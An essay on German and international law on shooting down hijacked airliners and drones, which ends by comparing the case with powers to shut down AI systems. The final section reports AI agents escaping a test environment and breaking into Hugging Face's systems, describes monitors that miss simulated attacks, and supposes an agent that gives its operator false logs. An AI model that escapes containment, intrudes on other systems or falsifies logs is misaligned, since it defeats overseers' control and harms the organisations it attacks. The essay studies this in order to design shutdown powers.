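Even if everybody preferred the same rule, that would not mean the passengers had agreed to die. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (2011), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein writes that the passengers "cannot be used to save the people in the building". German law accepts presumed consent in some situations, such as when a doctor operates on an unconscious patient. But the doctor acts for the patient's benefit, whereas shooting down the plane does not benefit the passengers. Erb and Neumann both reject presumed consent here, although they are open to other justifications for a shoot-down.

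### A sacrifice for the state

Otto Depenheuer, a constitutional lawyer, argued in 2007 that a state fighting for its existence may demand that its citizens give their lives. If so, the passengers die for the political community, much as soldiers do in war. The Court had not decided whether citizens have such a duty.

The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks. German law expects soldiers, police officers and firefighters to accept more danger than other people, but it does not let the state deliberately kill them to save others. Soldiers keep their basic rights, and those who volunteer have chosen the risk, unlike airline passengers.

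Most lawyers reject Depenheuer's argument because, as Schulze Zurmussen reports, they broadly agree that even an attack on the scale of September 11 would not threaten the existence of the constitutional order. Harder cases are conceivable, such as an attack on parliament in full session, but they are too unusual to support a general power to shoot down hijacked airliners.

There is also the practical problem that somebody would have to decide within minutes whether the hijacking of one aircraft was part of an attack on the state or the act of a single disturbed person.

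### Unlawful but perhaps excused

A German criminal court first asks whether an act meets the definition of an offense, then whether it was unlawful, and finally whether the accused was to blame. Shooting down an airliner plainly meets the definition of manslaughter, and some lawyers would call it murder. A pilot could still escape conviction through a justification, which makes the act lawful, or an excuse, which leaves it unlawful but removes the blame.

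Either a justification or an excuse would lead to an acquittal, but the difference affects what other people may do. The victims have a duty to tolerate a justified killing and no right to defend themselves, but they may resist a killing that is only excused, and others may try to stop it.

Section 34 of the criminal code justifies harming one interest to avert a danger to another that clearly outweighs it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, refuses to apply this when lives are at stake on both sides. In a 1988 case, a man had tried to kill a woman because he believed that an evil being called the "Cat King" would otherwise destroy millions of people. The judges held that even a danger to millions could not justify killing an uninvolved person. Most commentators agree.

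The disagreement is partly about what people owe one another. Section 34 is based on the idea that everyone has a duty to accept some harm to help others in an emergency. Critics of Erb's position say this duty cannot include giving up one's life. Erb answers that a person with seconds to live and no hope of rescue cannot reasonably expect protection if it means the deaths of other people who could still survive.

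Even on Erb's reading, it is also doubtful that section 34 could help a minister. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that parliament may not make it lawful to kill innocent passengers by authorizing it. If a specific law cannot give a minister this permission, a general clause in the criminal code, which parliament also wrote, presumably cannot either, though this is only an inference from the Court's reasoning.

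An excuse is therefore more promising. The code's excuse for emergencies covers people who act to save themselves, their relatives or others close to them, but not a minister or pilot protecting strangers. For such cases, legal scholars developed the *übergesetzlicher entschuldigender Notstand*, a non-statutory excuse for emergencies. It concerns whether one can fairly blame the individual for a decision made in a genuine conflict of conscience. Parliament deliberately left the doctrine out of the code when it reformed the criminal law in 1969, and the Federal Court of Justice has not decided whether to recognize it.

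A standard example is two climbers on one rope, one of whom can survive only by cutting the other loose. It does not fit the shooting down of a hijacked airliner very well, because the fighter pilot is in no danger himself.

The accused might also claim to have made an unavoidable mistake about the law because there was so little time to think. That claim would be hard for a defense minister or an alert pilot to make, since either would have had years to learn about the ruling. Schulze Zurmussen thinks a conviction is more likely than not, although the judges might accept the unwritten excuse.

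### Jung says he would give the order

Franz Josef Jung, Germany's defense minister, invoked this doctrine in March 2006, less than a month after the ruling, when he told a Berlin newspaper that he would order a shoot-down on the basis of an emergency beyond the statute. That April he suggested that an attack might already count as a case of defense, in which other principles applied. He said that when he was a conscript in air defense, he would not have checked in wartime whether an aircraft had uninvolved people aboard.

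He caused much more controversy in September 2007, when he told the magazine Focus that he would give the order to shoot down a plane if there was no other way to protect people. DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007) quotes him as saying that he wanted the constitution clarified but the governing parties could not agree, so in an emergency he would have to rely on something above the law.

Jung treated an excuse as though it gave him authority. The doctrine may spare a person from punishment for an unlawful act, but it does not make the order lawful or oblige anyone to obey it. Announcing the decision in advance also weakened his case for needing an excuse. A minister who has planned for years to break the law is in a different position from someone who faces the choice without warning, though he might still feel a real conflict when the moment came.

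Dieter Wiefelspütz, who had helped steer the 2005 law through parliament, accused Jung of "openly counting on a breach of constitution". Burkhard Hirsch said that no minister in the history of the Federal Republic had openly announced that he would ignore the Constitutional Court and order a crime. Petra Pau of the Left Party accused Jung of playing God. Mail & Guardian's *Minister ready to shoot down hijacked planes* (2007) describes an emotional session of parliament and reports calls for Jung's resignation. His own party was more supportive, and its defense expert, Bernd Siebert, told a newspaper that under the existing law the decision was ultimately Jung's.

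Bernhard Gertz, the head of the soldiers' association, warned that a pilot who carried out an order to fire risked "finding himself in the dock", according to Trend's *German Official's Hijack Plan Criticized* (2007).

Jung also told Focus that he and the air force leadership had decided that only pilots willing to carry out such an order would fly. The arrangement dated from around the 2006 soccer World Cup in Germany. An officer at an air defense center told another newspaper that refusal was unimaginable because the alert crews had discussed the matter beforehand.

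When the Greens asked for an explanation, the government denied that Jung or any other superior had ordered or carried out such questioning, and said that soldiers at a fighter wing had confirmed this to parliament's commissioner for the armed forces. Its reply is printed in the Bundestag's *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Abschuss bedrohlicher Flugzeuge* (2008). The accounts are hard to reconcile, but perhaps Jung described what was only an informal understanding as a formal selection.

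The Greens had also asked whether a pilot could refuse Jung's order. The government replied only that the defense minister "gives only lawful orders". This left the question open, since Jung had said that he might need to go beyond the law.

### Whether a pilot could follow such a rule

Germany's law on soldiers forbids them to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who obeys anyway is to blame only if he realizes that it is a crime or if this is obvious from what he knows. This gives some protection to a soldier who receives a confusing order, but much less to an interceptor pilot who has followed the public argument about the ruling and can see passengers through the windows.

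An excuse also covers only the person to whom it applies. Even if a court later accepted that the minister had faced an impossible conflict, the pilot would need his own excuse, and so might the officers who passed on the order. Each of them would have to decide within minutes whether to take part in a probably unlawful act. On September 11, NEADS officers withheld an order partly because they were unsure how pilots should carry it out. German officers could have the same doubts and might also wonder whether they were committing a crime.

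Some writers think that shooting down an airliner could be right in an extreme case but should remain illegal. An official would then break the ban only if the evidence was so strong that he was prepared to answer for his decision in court. This might keep shoot-downs from becoming a routine option.

But fear of prosecution does not depend on how strong the evidence of an attack is. It may stop a conscientious pilot from firing when an attack is nearly certain, yet fail to stop a reckless pilot who has little reason to fire. It also works badly when several people have to cooperate, because any one of them can block the order by refusing.

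Selecting willing pilots would make cooperation more likely, but it would turn a personal exception into a plan. The 2005 law at least required warnings and specified which minister had to decide. A private understanding between a minister and his pilots would have the same aim without those safeguards. The doctrine seems a reasonable way to judge someone after a catastrophe, but it is a poor basis for training a pilot or preparing an order.

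### The audience as jury

The lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach dramatized the dispute in his play "Terror", which opened in Berlin and Frankfurt on October 3, 2015. The defendant, a fictional air force major named Lars Koch, shot down a hijacked airliner against orders. The plane had 164 people aboard, and terrorists were flying it toward a stadium holding 70,000. The audience hears the evidence and then votes on whether Koch is guilty.

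On October 17, 2016, television viewers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland voted on a film version. *Das (Fernseh-)Spiel mit der Terrorangst* (Franzetti, 2016) gives the results by country. The theater figures below come from Lyric Hammersmith's *Guilty. Not Guilty. What’s already been decided…* and *Partizipation an der Urteilsfindung* (Røe, 2022), except those for the single performance, which come from the review site Everything Theatre.

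| Vote | Number of people | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| German television, 2016 | 609,045 | 86.9% |
| Austrian television, 2016 | Not given | 86.9% |
| Swiss television, 2016 | Not given | 84% |
| Theaters worldwide, by mid-2017 | 330,861 | 61% |
| Theaters in 31 countries, by late 2022 | 558,469 | 63.4% |
| One London performance, 2017 | 300 | 65% |

The Austrian percentage is the same as the German one, so it may come from a joint count. By November 2025, the theater audience had grown to 603,129 people in 32 countries.

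Television viewers were much more likely to acquit than theatergoers. Only about 9% of the German television audience voted, and they had a few minutes to do so by telephone or online. The broadcast also came within months of terrorist attacks in Nice and Brussels. Theater audiences had watched the whole trial together, but they had chosen to buy tickets, so neither group represents the public.

The staging may also affect the audience's verdict. In 2017 the review site The Upcoming reported that 91.7% of performances had ended in an acquittal. If each member of a 200-person audience voted independently, with a 61% chance of acquitting, only about one performance in 2,000 would end in a conviction. The actual rate was about one in twelve. Audiences therefore differed more than chance would explain, perhaps because of the production, the cast or local opinion.

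Schirach gave his play an unusually strong case for firing. With 164 people aboard and 70,000 at risk in the stadium, firing would lower expected deaths even if the chance of an attack was only about one in 400. That assumes the crash would kill everyone in the stadium, far more people than died on September 11. Koch also knows much more than a real pilot would, although he cannot see whether the passengers are about to break into the cockpit. The play complicates the case by having nobody evacuate the stadium.

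Lawyers complained mainly about the choice Schirach gave the audience. Heribert Prantl, a journalist and former judge, pointed out that a real court could find Koch guilty and give him a light sentence. Thomas Fischer, a federal judge, thought viewers had been wrongly instructed about the law and had never heard the decisive question. Reinhardt (2017) wrote that the television vote had nothing to do with a real criminal trial. Schulze Zurmussen noted that the play never explains the difference between a justification and an excuse, and that the judge describes the issue at different points as obedience to the constitution, justice and guilt.

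Røe goes too far in reading the acquittals as votes against human dignity, the principle behind the ruling. Someone could vote "not guilty" because they thought Koch did the right thing, or because they thought he did wrong but did not deserve prison. The second reason is compatible with everything the Court decided. Schirach was more struck by the minority, telling The Theatre Times that he was surprised to find 40 percent of theatergoers siding with the prosecutor.

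A controlled survey could separate these reasons by asking a random sample whether parliament should permit a shoot-down, whether a pilot who fired would act wrongly, and whether a court should punish him. It could also vary the number of people at risk and the chance that the attack was real between groups of respondents. The votes on "Terror" do neither, so they are much better evidence of sympathy for Koch than of support for a law like the one the Court struck down.

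## Who may decide now in Germany and elsewhere

German law still allows nobody to order the shooting down of an airliner with innocent people aboard. Since 2006 the Constitutional Court has relaxed its limits on using military weapons inside Germany, and parliament has relied on that change to let the armed forces shoot down drones. When more than one German state is in danger, even milder steps against aircraft with people aboard now require a decision by the whole cabinet, where previously one minister could decide.

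### Military weapons at home, but only in a catastrophe

In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court's First Senate, one of its two chambers, struck down only section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act. Bavaria and Hesse had challenged the Act's other rules on the armed forces in a separate case before the Second Senate, which wanted to depart from three points in the First Senate's reasoning. The First Senate would not abandon them, so the judges of both had to settle the disagreement together as the Plenary. Fifteen of them did so on July 3, 2012.

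None of the three points concerned human dignity, and the Plenary did not change that part of the ruling. The First Senate had derived the federation's power to pass the Act from Article 35, which covers help for the states in disasters. The Plenary found a firmer basis in the federal power over air transport, reasoning that a gap in one state's defenses would probably endanger other states too.

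The bigger change was that the Plenary dropped the First Senate's 2006 rule that soldiers helping the police could use only the kinds of weapons police have. It relied mainly on a comparison of Article 35 of the Basic Law, which lets the armed forces support the police in a disaster, with Article 87a(4), which lets them support the police against an insurgency. Lawyers agree that soldiers may use military weapons against insurgents who have such weapons. Parliament had drawn both provisions from a single draft, so the Plenary saw no reason to read the same words more narrowly in a disaster.

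It set strict conditions, however:

- The event must be a catastrophe. It is not enough that a state's police cannot cope.
- The catastrophe must already be in motion, and grave harm must be about to follow in all probability.
- Military force must be the last resort.
- Danger from a crowd of demonstrators does not count.

An airliner diving at a city would meet these conditions, but one that had only stopped answering would not. The second condition is hard to apply to cases in between, because clear signs of an attack may come only in the last minutes. General Eberhart described the same difficulty for American commanders.

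Justice Gaier dissented on the use of military weapons. He thought the parliament of 1968 had plainly meant to allow armed deployments only against armed insurgents, and that terms such as "catastrophic" were too vague to keep soldiers away from large protests. The government had recently tried and failed to get an amendment allowing military weapons in grave accidents, and he objected that the Court was now allowing what parliament had refused.

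### The whole cabinet, even when time is short

The Plenary upheld the First Senate's view that under Article 35(3), which covers disasters in more than one state, only the cabinet as a body could send in the armed forces. It added that the cabinet could not hand the decision to one of its members. Unlike other parts of the Basic Law, Article 35(3) names no substitute for urgent cases. The rules on home searches, for example, let the police act without a judge's order if waiting would be dangerous.

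The judges knew this might leave people unprotected, but they held that neither the purpose of the article nor the state's duty to protect life could override such clear wording, which parliament had chosen after a long and bitter argument.

On March 20, 2013, the Second Senate applied this to the Aviation Security Act. It struck down the sentences that let the defense minister decide urgent cases affecting several states and upheld the other rules on the armed forces, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013).

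This makes a timely decision very unlikely. Lepsius estimates that officials would have half an hour at most. In that time they would have to reach the chancellor and more than a dozen ministers, explain what radar showed and the fighter pilots reported, and get an answer. The Plenary did not discuss whether ministers could decide by telephone. Even a decision by telephone may be too slow, since Cheney took about ten minutes on September 11 with no cabinet to consult.

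Gaier agreed that the Basic Law required a cabinet decision, but he called this "simply dysfunctional" for military weapons. He inferred that the drafters of Article 35 could not have had such weapons in mind, because they would not then have given the decision to such a slow body. This is a convincing guess about what the drafters intended in 1968. It also exposes a weakness in the Plenary's decision, which interpreted the rule on weapons in light of modern threats but the rule on the cabinet literally. The majority could answer that the text specifies who decides but not which weapons soldiers may use.

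The requirement delays warning shots and forced landings, but it cannot delay a lawful shoot-down of a passenger airliner, because German law does not permit one.

### What fighters may do beside a renegade aircraft

NATO or Germany's own air security center may classify an aircraft as a renegade. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2006 that German authorities are then responsible for dealing with it in German airspace. Airliners cross borders quickly, so neighboring countries have to cooperate. In February 2026 the German parliament approved an agreement with Austria, signed in December 2022, on non-military threats from the air (Bundestag, *Gesetz zu dem Abkommen vom 9. Dezember 2022*, 2026).

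Interceptors can do much of their work without a cabinet decision. Under section 15, they may check, divert or warn an aircraft when air traffic control asks. The Court treats this as technical help, like guiding a pilot who is lost or ill. The Eurofighters that met the Corendon airliner in October 2026 were probably acting under section 15.

The fighters lose that legal basis once officials establish that someone means to use the aircraft as a weapon. The Second Senate held that the fighters are then there to threaten or intimidate, so they may continue only under sections 13 and 14, after the necessary decision. If the airliner endangers several states, the cabinet must make that decision. The pilots therefore need higher approval when the danger has become clear and the least time remains.

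With that approval, they may still take every step in the 2005 law up to warning shots, but they may not fire at the aircraft. Gaier therefore thought such measures were unlikely to stop a renegade, and a hijacker who knows the law will know that the aircraft may not be shot down. The measures are more useful against a pilot who is lost, confused or undecided, as most pilots intercepted since 2001 have been.

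The same limit applies to an attacker flying alone. The 2006 ruling held that shooting down such a plane would not violate the attacker's human dignity, and Gaier thought that after 2012 parliament could perhaps allow it without amending the Basic Law. Parliament has not done so, and the Aviation Security Act still gives no power to shoot down a stolen motor glider, even if the pilot really means to crash it into a Frankfurt skyscraper.

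### The drone law of 2026

Parliament acted on drones first because more of them were seen over power plants and other critical sites after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The previous coalition drafted a change in January 2025, but it never became law. The draft, *Formulierungshilfe Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2025), noted that section 14 allowed warning shots but no armed force against drones.

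Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent parliament a new bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), on December 12, 2025. The Bundestag adopted it unchanged on February 26, 2026, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it, as did the far-right AfD. On March 6 the Bundesrat, the states' chamber, decided not to seek a compromise procedure, according to its own *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). By June the Bundeswehr's *Drohnenabwehr* (2026) described the gaps in the Act as closed.

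The new section 15a lets the armed forces use weapons or other means, such as jammers that cut a drone's radio link, against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. According to the government's explanation, the circumstances must point to an attack on people or on a critical facility, and force must be the only way to avert it. Examples include a drone carrying explosives or chemicals toward a crowd, and an attack on a gas terminal.

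The law also changed who gives the order when only one state is in danger. Previously, the defense minister decided personally, in consultation with the interior minister. Under the new section 13(2), the state still has to request help, but the defense ministry decides and only has to inform the interior ministry.

Naming the ministry instead of the minister allows officials inside the ministry to take the decision. The German government also said that powers over particular measures could go to others, such as the chief of the air force. It argued that the Basic Law permits this because Article 35(2), on disasters in a single state, does not specify who must decide for the federation. A German officer may therefore be able to order fire on a drone, much as American generals have been able to order fire on airliners since 2001.

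Section 13(2) contains no restriction to drones, so the ministry can presumably also delegate the decision to fire warning shots at a light aircraft with a pilot aboard, if the aircraft endangers only one state.

There is no such shortcut when the danger affects several states. The government's explanation mentions simultaneous drone attacks in different places as a case for the new power, but simultaneous attacks on Munich and Hamburg would endanger two states, so the cabinet would have to decide.

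| Situation | Who decides | What the armed forces may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft silent or off course, no sign of an attack | The chief of the air force, with the minister's general authorization, when air traffic control asks | Check, divert, warn |
| Suspected attack with people aboard, one state in danger | The defense ministry, at the state's request | Force away, force to land, threaten, fire warning shots |
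| The same, several states in danger | The whole cabinet, with no substitute | The same |
| Drone attack, one state in danger | The defense ministry, at the state's request | All of these, and also shoot down or jam |
| Drone attack, several states in danger | The whole cabinet, with no substitute | The same as for one state |

Even delegation may be too slow for a small drone, which at 20 meters per second covers a kilometer in 50 seconds. The Plenary forbade deploying the armed forces before a catastrophe is under way, so nobody can issue the order the day before. The best solution is probably to station an officer with delegated authority beside the weapon and prepare the state's request in advance.

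This would work at a summit or a large festival, but elsewhere there may be no weapon nearby. According to the German government, the armed forces do not generally keep units ready to help the police, though they have made exceptions for major events. A faster order helps little if the nearest soldiers who could carry it out are an hour away. Washington faced a similar problem on September 11, when fighters were unarmed or far away.

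### Why it matters that nobody is aboard

A drone has no passengers or crew, so the 2006 dignity objection does not apply. Shooting one down destroys its owner's property, and the law can limit property rights far more easily than the right to life.

Bringing down a drone can still kill people underneath, so the duty to choose the least harmful measure applies to drones too. Section 14(2) also forbids any measure whose damage is clearly out of proportion to its benefit. A jammer may be safer than a missile, but a drone that loses its radio link can also fall on somebody.

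If the aircraft is empty, the probability of an attack above which firing saves lives on average is also lower. This threshold is the number of people the debris would kill divided by the number the attack would kill at the target. If debris would kill one person and the attack fifty, the threshold is 2%, compared with 14% for the airliner approaching a large building.

German law requires a probability much higher than 2%, since catastrophic harm must be about to follow in all probability. Soldiers may therefore have to hold fire when firing would save lives on average. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because many suspicious drones are likely to belong to hobby pilots, and the police remain responsible for those. But the gap shows that the conditions for using soldiers at home come partly from a historical fear of soldiers acting as police, as well as from concern for the people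 in the aircraft, and that fear is just as relevant when the aircraft is empty.

Somebody must also be sure that the aircraft is empty. The Iranian crew who fired on Flight 752 thought they were aiming at something like a cruise missile, so a power to shoot only at unmanned aircraft would not have prevented that mistake.

### Defense or disaster

The limits in Article 35 do not apply when the armed forces are defending the country. The Bundestag's research service explained in *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (2025) that this can include action against a foreign state's drones in peacetime. Parliament need not declare a state of defense or approve the deployment first. Whether an attack comes from outside depends on who is behind the flight, so even a drone that a foreign intelligence officer launched from a field in Brandenburg could count.

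The armed forces have a separate power to stop drones over or near their own sites, whoever is flying them. Elsewhere, they need to know whether they are dealing with a foreign state or a private person, which radar seldom shows. The research service raised the possibility of presuming in doubtful cases that the military is responsible. The 2026 law took the more modest step of requiring the federal police to tell the armed forces at once about drones that might be a matter for defense.

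The debate intensified in August 2026, after a failed drone attack at Leipzig airport. Daniel Günther, the premier of Schleswig-Holstein, wanted to allow military deployments at home because it was hardly possible to tell whether a drone was a foreign or a domestic threat, according to *Günter* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026) reports that he was considering an amendment to the Basic Law. An expert in Volmer (2026), *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, thought that the police would be unable to handle fiber-optic drones, even if they could handle others. Operators steer these drones through a thin cable, so there is no radio link to jam.

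Some constitutional lawyers disagree that the Basic Law is the obstacle. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) describes a post proposing that the armed forces handle reconnaissance drones over military sites and the state police handle those over civilian ones. This is easier to apply than a test of who sent the drone, because officials know at once what kind of site it is flying over. Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, argues that Germany needs neither a broader definition of defense nor a constitutional amendment, as long as police and soldiers practice together.

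Groh is probably right about most drones, where the difficulty is finding them and having the means nearby to stop them. September 11 also showed how much can go wrong between agencies that have not rehearsed the situation they face. But practice cannot remove the requirement that the cabinet decide when several states are in danger. Only a constitutional amendment, or a convincing claim that the case is one of defense, could remove it.

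Treating the hijacking of an airliner as a matter of defense would be a much bigger step. It would avoid the requirement for a cabinet decision, and the 2006 ruling left open how the passengers' dignity must be protected in a war, though they would be just as innocent whoever had sent the hijackers. But officials would first have to establish within minutes that a foreign power was behind the hijacking. In Frankfurt in 2003, it took about half an hour to learn that the pilot was acting alone.

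### Poland's similar ruling

Poland's aviation law once contained a clause much like section 14(3). It allowed the destruction of a civil aircraft if state security required it and the air defense command concluded that somebody was using the aircraft unlawfully, in particular for a terrorist attack. The Constitutional Tribunal struck the clause down on September 30, 2008, in case K 44/07, citing the right to life and human dignity, as the German judges had two years earlier.

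The German and Polish constitutional courts have reached much the same conclusion about innocent passengers. The Polish judges knew the German decision and were working with a constitution that also puts dignity at its center, so their ruling is not fully independent support for the German one. Their ruling still shows that the objection is not unique to one court or to Germany's history.

Poland has used force against aircraft with no one aboard. In September 2025 its air force shot down one of the Russian drones that had entered its airspace, and a Dutch F-35 stationed in Poland shot down another, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

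By contrast, neither the United States nor Canada has published a rule that forbids a shoot-down order when innocent passengers are aboard.

### Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention

The international rule on firing on civil aircraft is Article 3 bis, an amendment to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in May 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on September 1, 1983. The Boeing 747 had strayed into Soviet airspace, and all 269 people aboard were killed. The amendment entered into force in 1998.

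Under the article, every state "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". A state that intercepts an aircraft must not endanger it or the people aboard. A state may order a civil aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think it is being used for purposes contrary to the Convention. Pilots must obey such orders.

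The dispute about hijackings comes from the next sentence of the ban, which provides that the article does not change states' rights and duties under the United Nations Charter. The Charter recognizes a right of self-defense against an armed attack, so a government could argue that it may shoot down an airliner that hijackers are about to fly into a city.

That argument is fairly strong for an attack like those of September 11. The UN Security Council condemned those attacks the next day in a resolution that also recognized the right of self-defense. The argument is weaker for a lone pilot with a private grievance who steals an airliner at a domestic airport. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defense under the UN Charter covers attacks by private groups, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice described it as a right against an armed attack by another state. Even if it does cover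 private groups, it is hard to extend to one such pilot.

Some lawyers avoid the problem by reading the article as protecting only foreign aircraft. Because the Chicago Convention is an agreement about international aviation, they argue, a government that shoots down its own country's airliner in its own airspace breaks no promise to another state. The treaty's purpose and the Korean disaster behind the amendment make this reading plausible, although the article does not mention foreign aircraft. It would leave foreign airliners better protected than domestic ones, even though a commander would have the same reasons to fire or hold back in either case.

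A less convincing way around the ban is to argue that an airliner stops being civil once hijackers use it as a weapon. The Convention distinguishes civil aircraft from state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service, and hijackers do not put an airliner into any state's service. The passengers the article protects are also still aboard.

Even if a government wins this argument, it has shown only that shooting down the airliner would not wrong other states. It still owes duties to the passengers. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both Germany and Poland, permits lethal force when absolutely necessary to defend people from unlawful violence. It does not specify whether this can justify killing people who are victims of the same violence. A right of self-defense under the Charter also cannot give a German minister a power that the minister lacks under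 the Basic Law.

Unmanned aircraft again raise fewer difficulties. In February 2023 the United States shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon off South Carolina. The Bundestag's research services cite the international lawyer Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who considered this lawful because the balloon was violating American airspace and the United States had no other reasonably available way to stop it. He added that considerations of humanity could not rule out force, because nobody was aboard.

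## What the case shows about acting against AI threats

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Within a few weeks, according to the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain agents. Politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed letting governments order such a system shut down.

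An official giving that order would face some of the same problems as one ordering a shoot-down. The information would be doubtful, time might be short, and the order could harm people who had no part in the attack. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, compares shutdown powers with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. The paper does not make the comparison with hijacked airliners, and the lessons for AI drawn from it are inferences, not established findings.

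### Who could order a shutdown in late 2026

A company can usually stop its own agents faster than a government can. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after the Hugging Face breach. When its monitoring raises an alarm, staff on duty must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is OpenAI's own, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

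The European Commission already has legal power to take an AI model off the market. On August 2, 2026, it began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

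This power suits a dangerous product better than an attack in progress. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first formal requests for information went out three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

EU law may offer a quicker route. A recital of the AI Act, in the copy on Springlex (2024), gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that article, authorities must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act, but they can act first if the matter is too urgent to wait. The draft rules on proceedings under the AI Act also included interim measures for urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI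 Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Some argue that an exemption for research excludes such testing. A recall also might not stop an agent that had already escaped, since it would mainly take the model away from customers.

American officials have no comparable power over a rogue AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. A president might claim emergency power under Article II, as government lawyers did for shoot-downs, but that power is less secure over private companies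 than over military pilots. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would fill part of this gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after certain serious incidents. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

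Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar idea in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026. In November his administration recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. In Britain, members of parliament proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, but TechRound reported in May that the government had not approved it.

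| Who | What they could do | Legal status | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause its own agents | Company rule | Within 30 minutes of an alarm, unless it is false |
| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In force since August 2026 | Normally after at least ten working days for a reply; sooner if urgent |
| US secretary of homeland security | Order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system | Bill | After consulting two other officials; no deadline |
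| California | Order an immediate shutdown | Recommendation | No published procedure |
| British government | Order a shutdown of an AI system or data center | Proposed amendment | After advance notice to the operator |

### Late and false reports

The FAA's slowest warnings on September 11 took more than half an hour, but the reporting rules for AI allow far longer. California's SB 53, in the text on Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal bill also allows 15 days. These deadlines are reasonable for investigating an incident afterward, but a government that relied on the reports would often learn of an attack only after it was over.

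The Hugging Face breach suggests that there may sometimes be more time to stop an AI threat than a hijacked airliner. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own judgment after the event, and other attacks may be much faster. But if OpenAI is right, better detection would have made the most difference, as it would have for United 93.

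Detection is still unreliable. Axios reports that in a test with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

A false report could also be deliberate. The FAA made an honest mistake when it reported that American 11 was still flying, but Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an AI agent gives false logs to the company running it, so the company's staff see nothing wrong while the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations. An official could not check on the agent by sight, as a fighter pilot can by looking into an airliner's cockpit, and would need independent evidence from the victims or from another company.

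### From the order to the people who carry it out

NEADS officers did not pass Vice President Cheney's order to the pilots, partly because they did not know how the pilots should carry it out. An order to "shut down the AI" could be just as unclear, since it might mean suspending one customer's account, stopping one model everywhere or disconnecting a whole data center. The federal bill lists several measures that companies must be able to take, which would help as recognized rules of engagement help a pilot.

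It also requires the company to confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government to verify this. Cheney had no such confirmation when he told Rumsfeld that the pilots had his order.

To stop a rogue AI system, the government may need an organization it has never dealt with. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps, from monitoring the system to cutting its power from the grid. Depending on the step, officials might need the developer, a cloud provider, the data center's operator, several network companies or an electric utility. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

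The imaginary case also shows a probable gap in the federal bill. In it, a mid-sized company has licensed a powerful model, adapted it and run it as an agent on rented computers. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology, so this one would probably be exempt. The secretary could give the model's developer an order, but the developer could not carry it out because it has no control over the adapted version.

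### Consulting when time is short

The federal AI bill requires the secretary to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, even if one of them is out of reach. Unlike the American rules for airliners, it makes no exception for when time is short. Consulting two officials is less demanding than getting a cabinet decision, as Germany requires, but it could also take too long.

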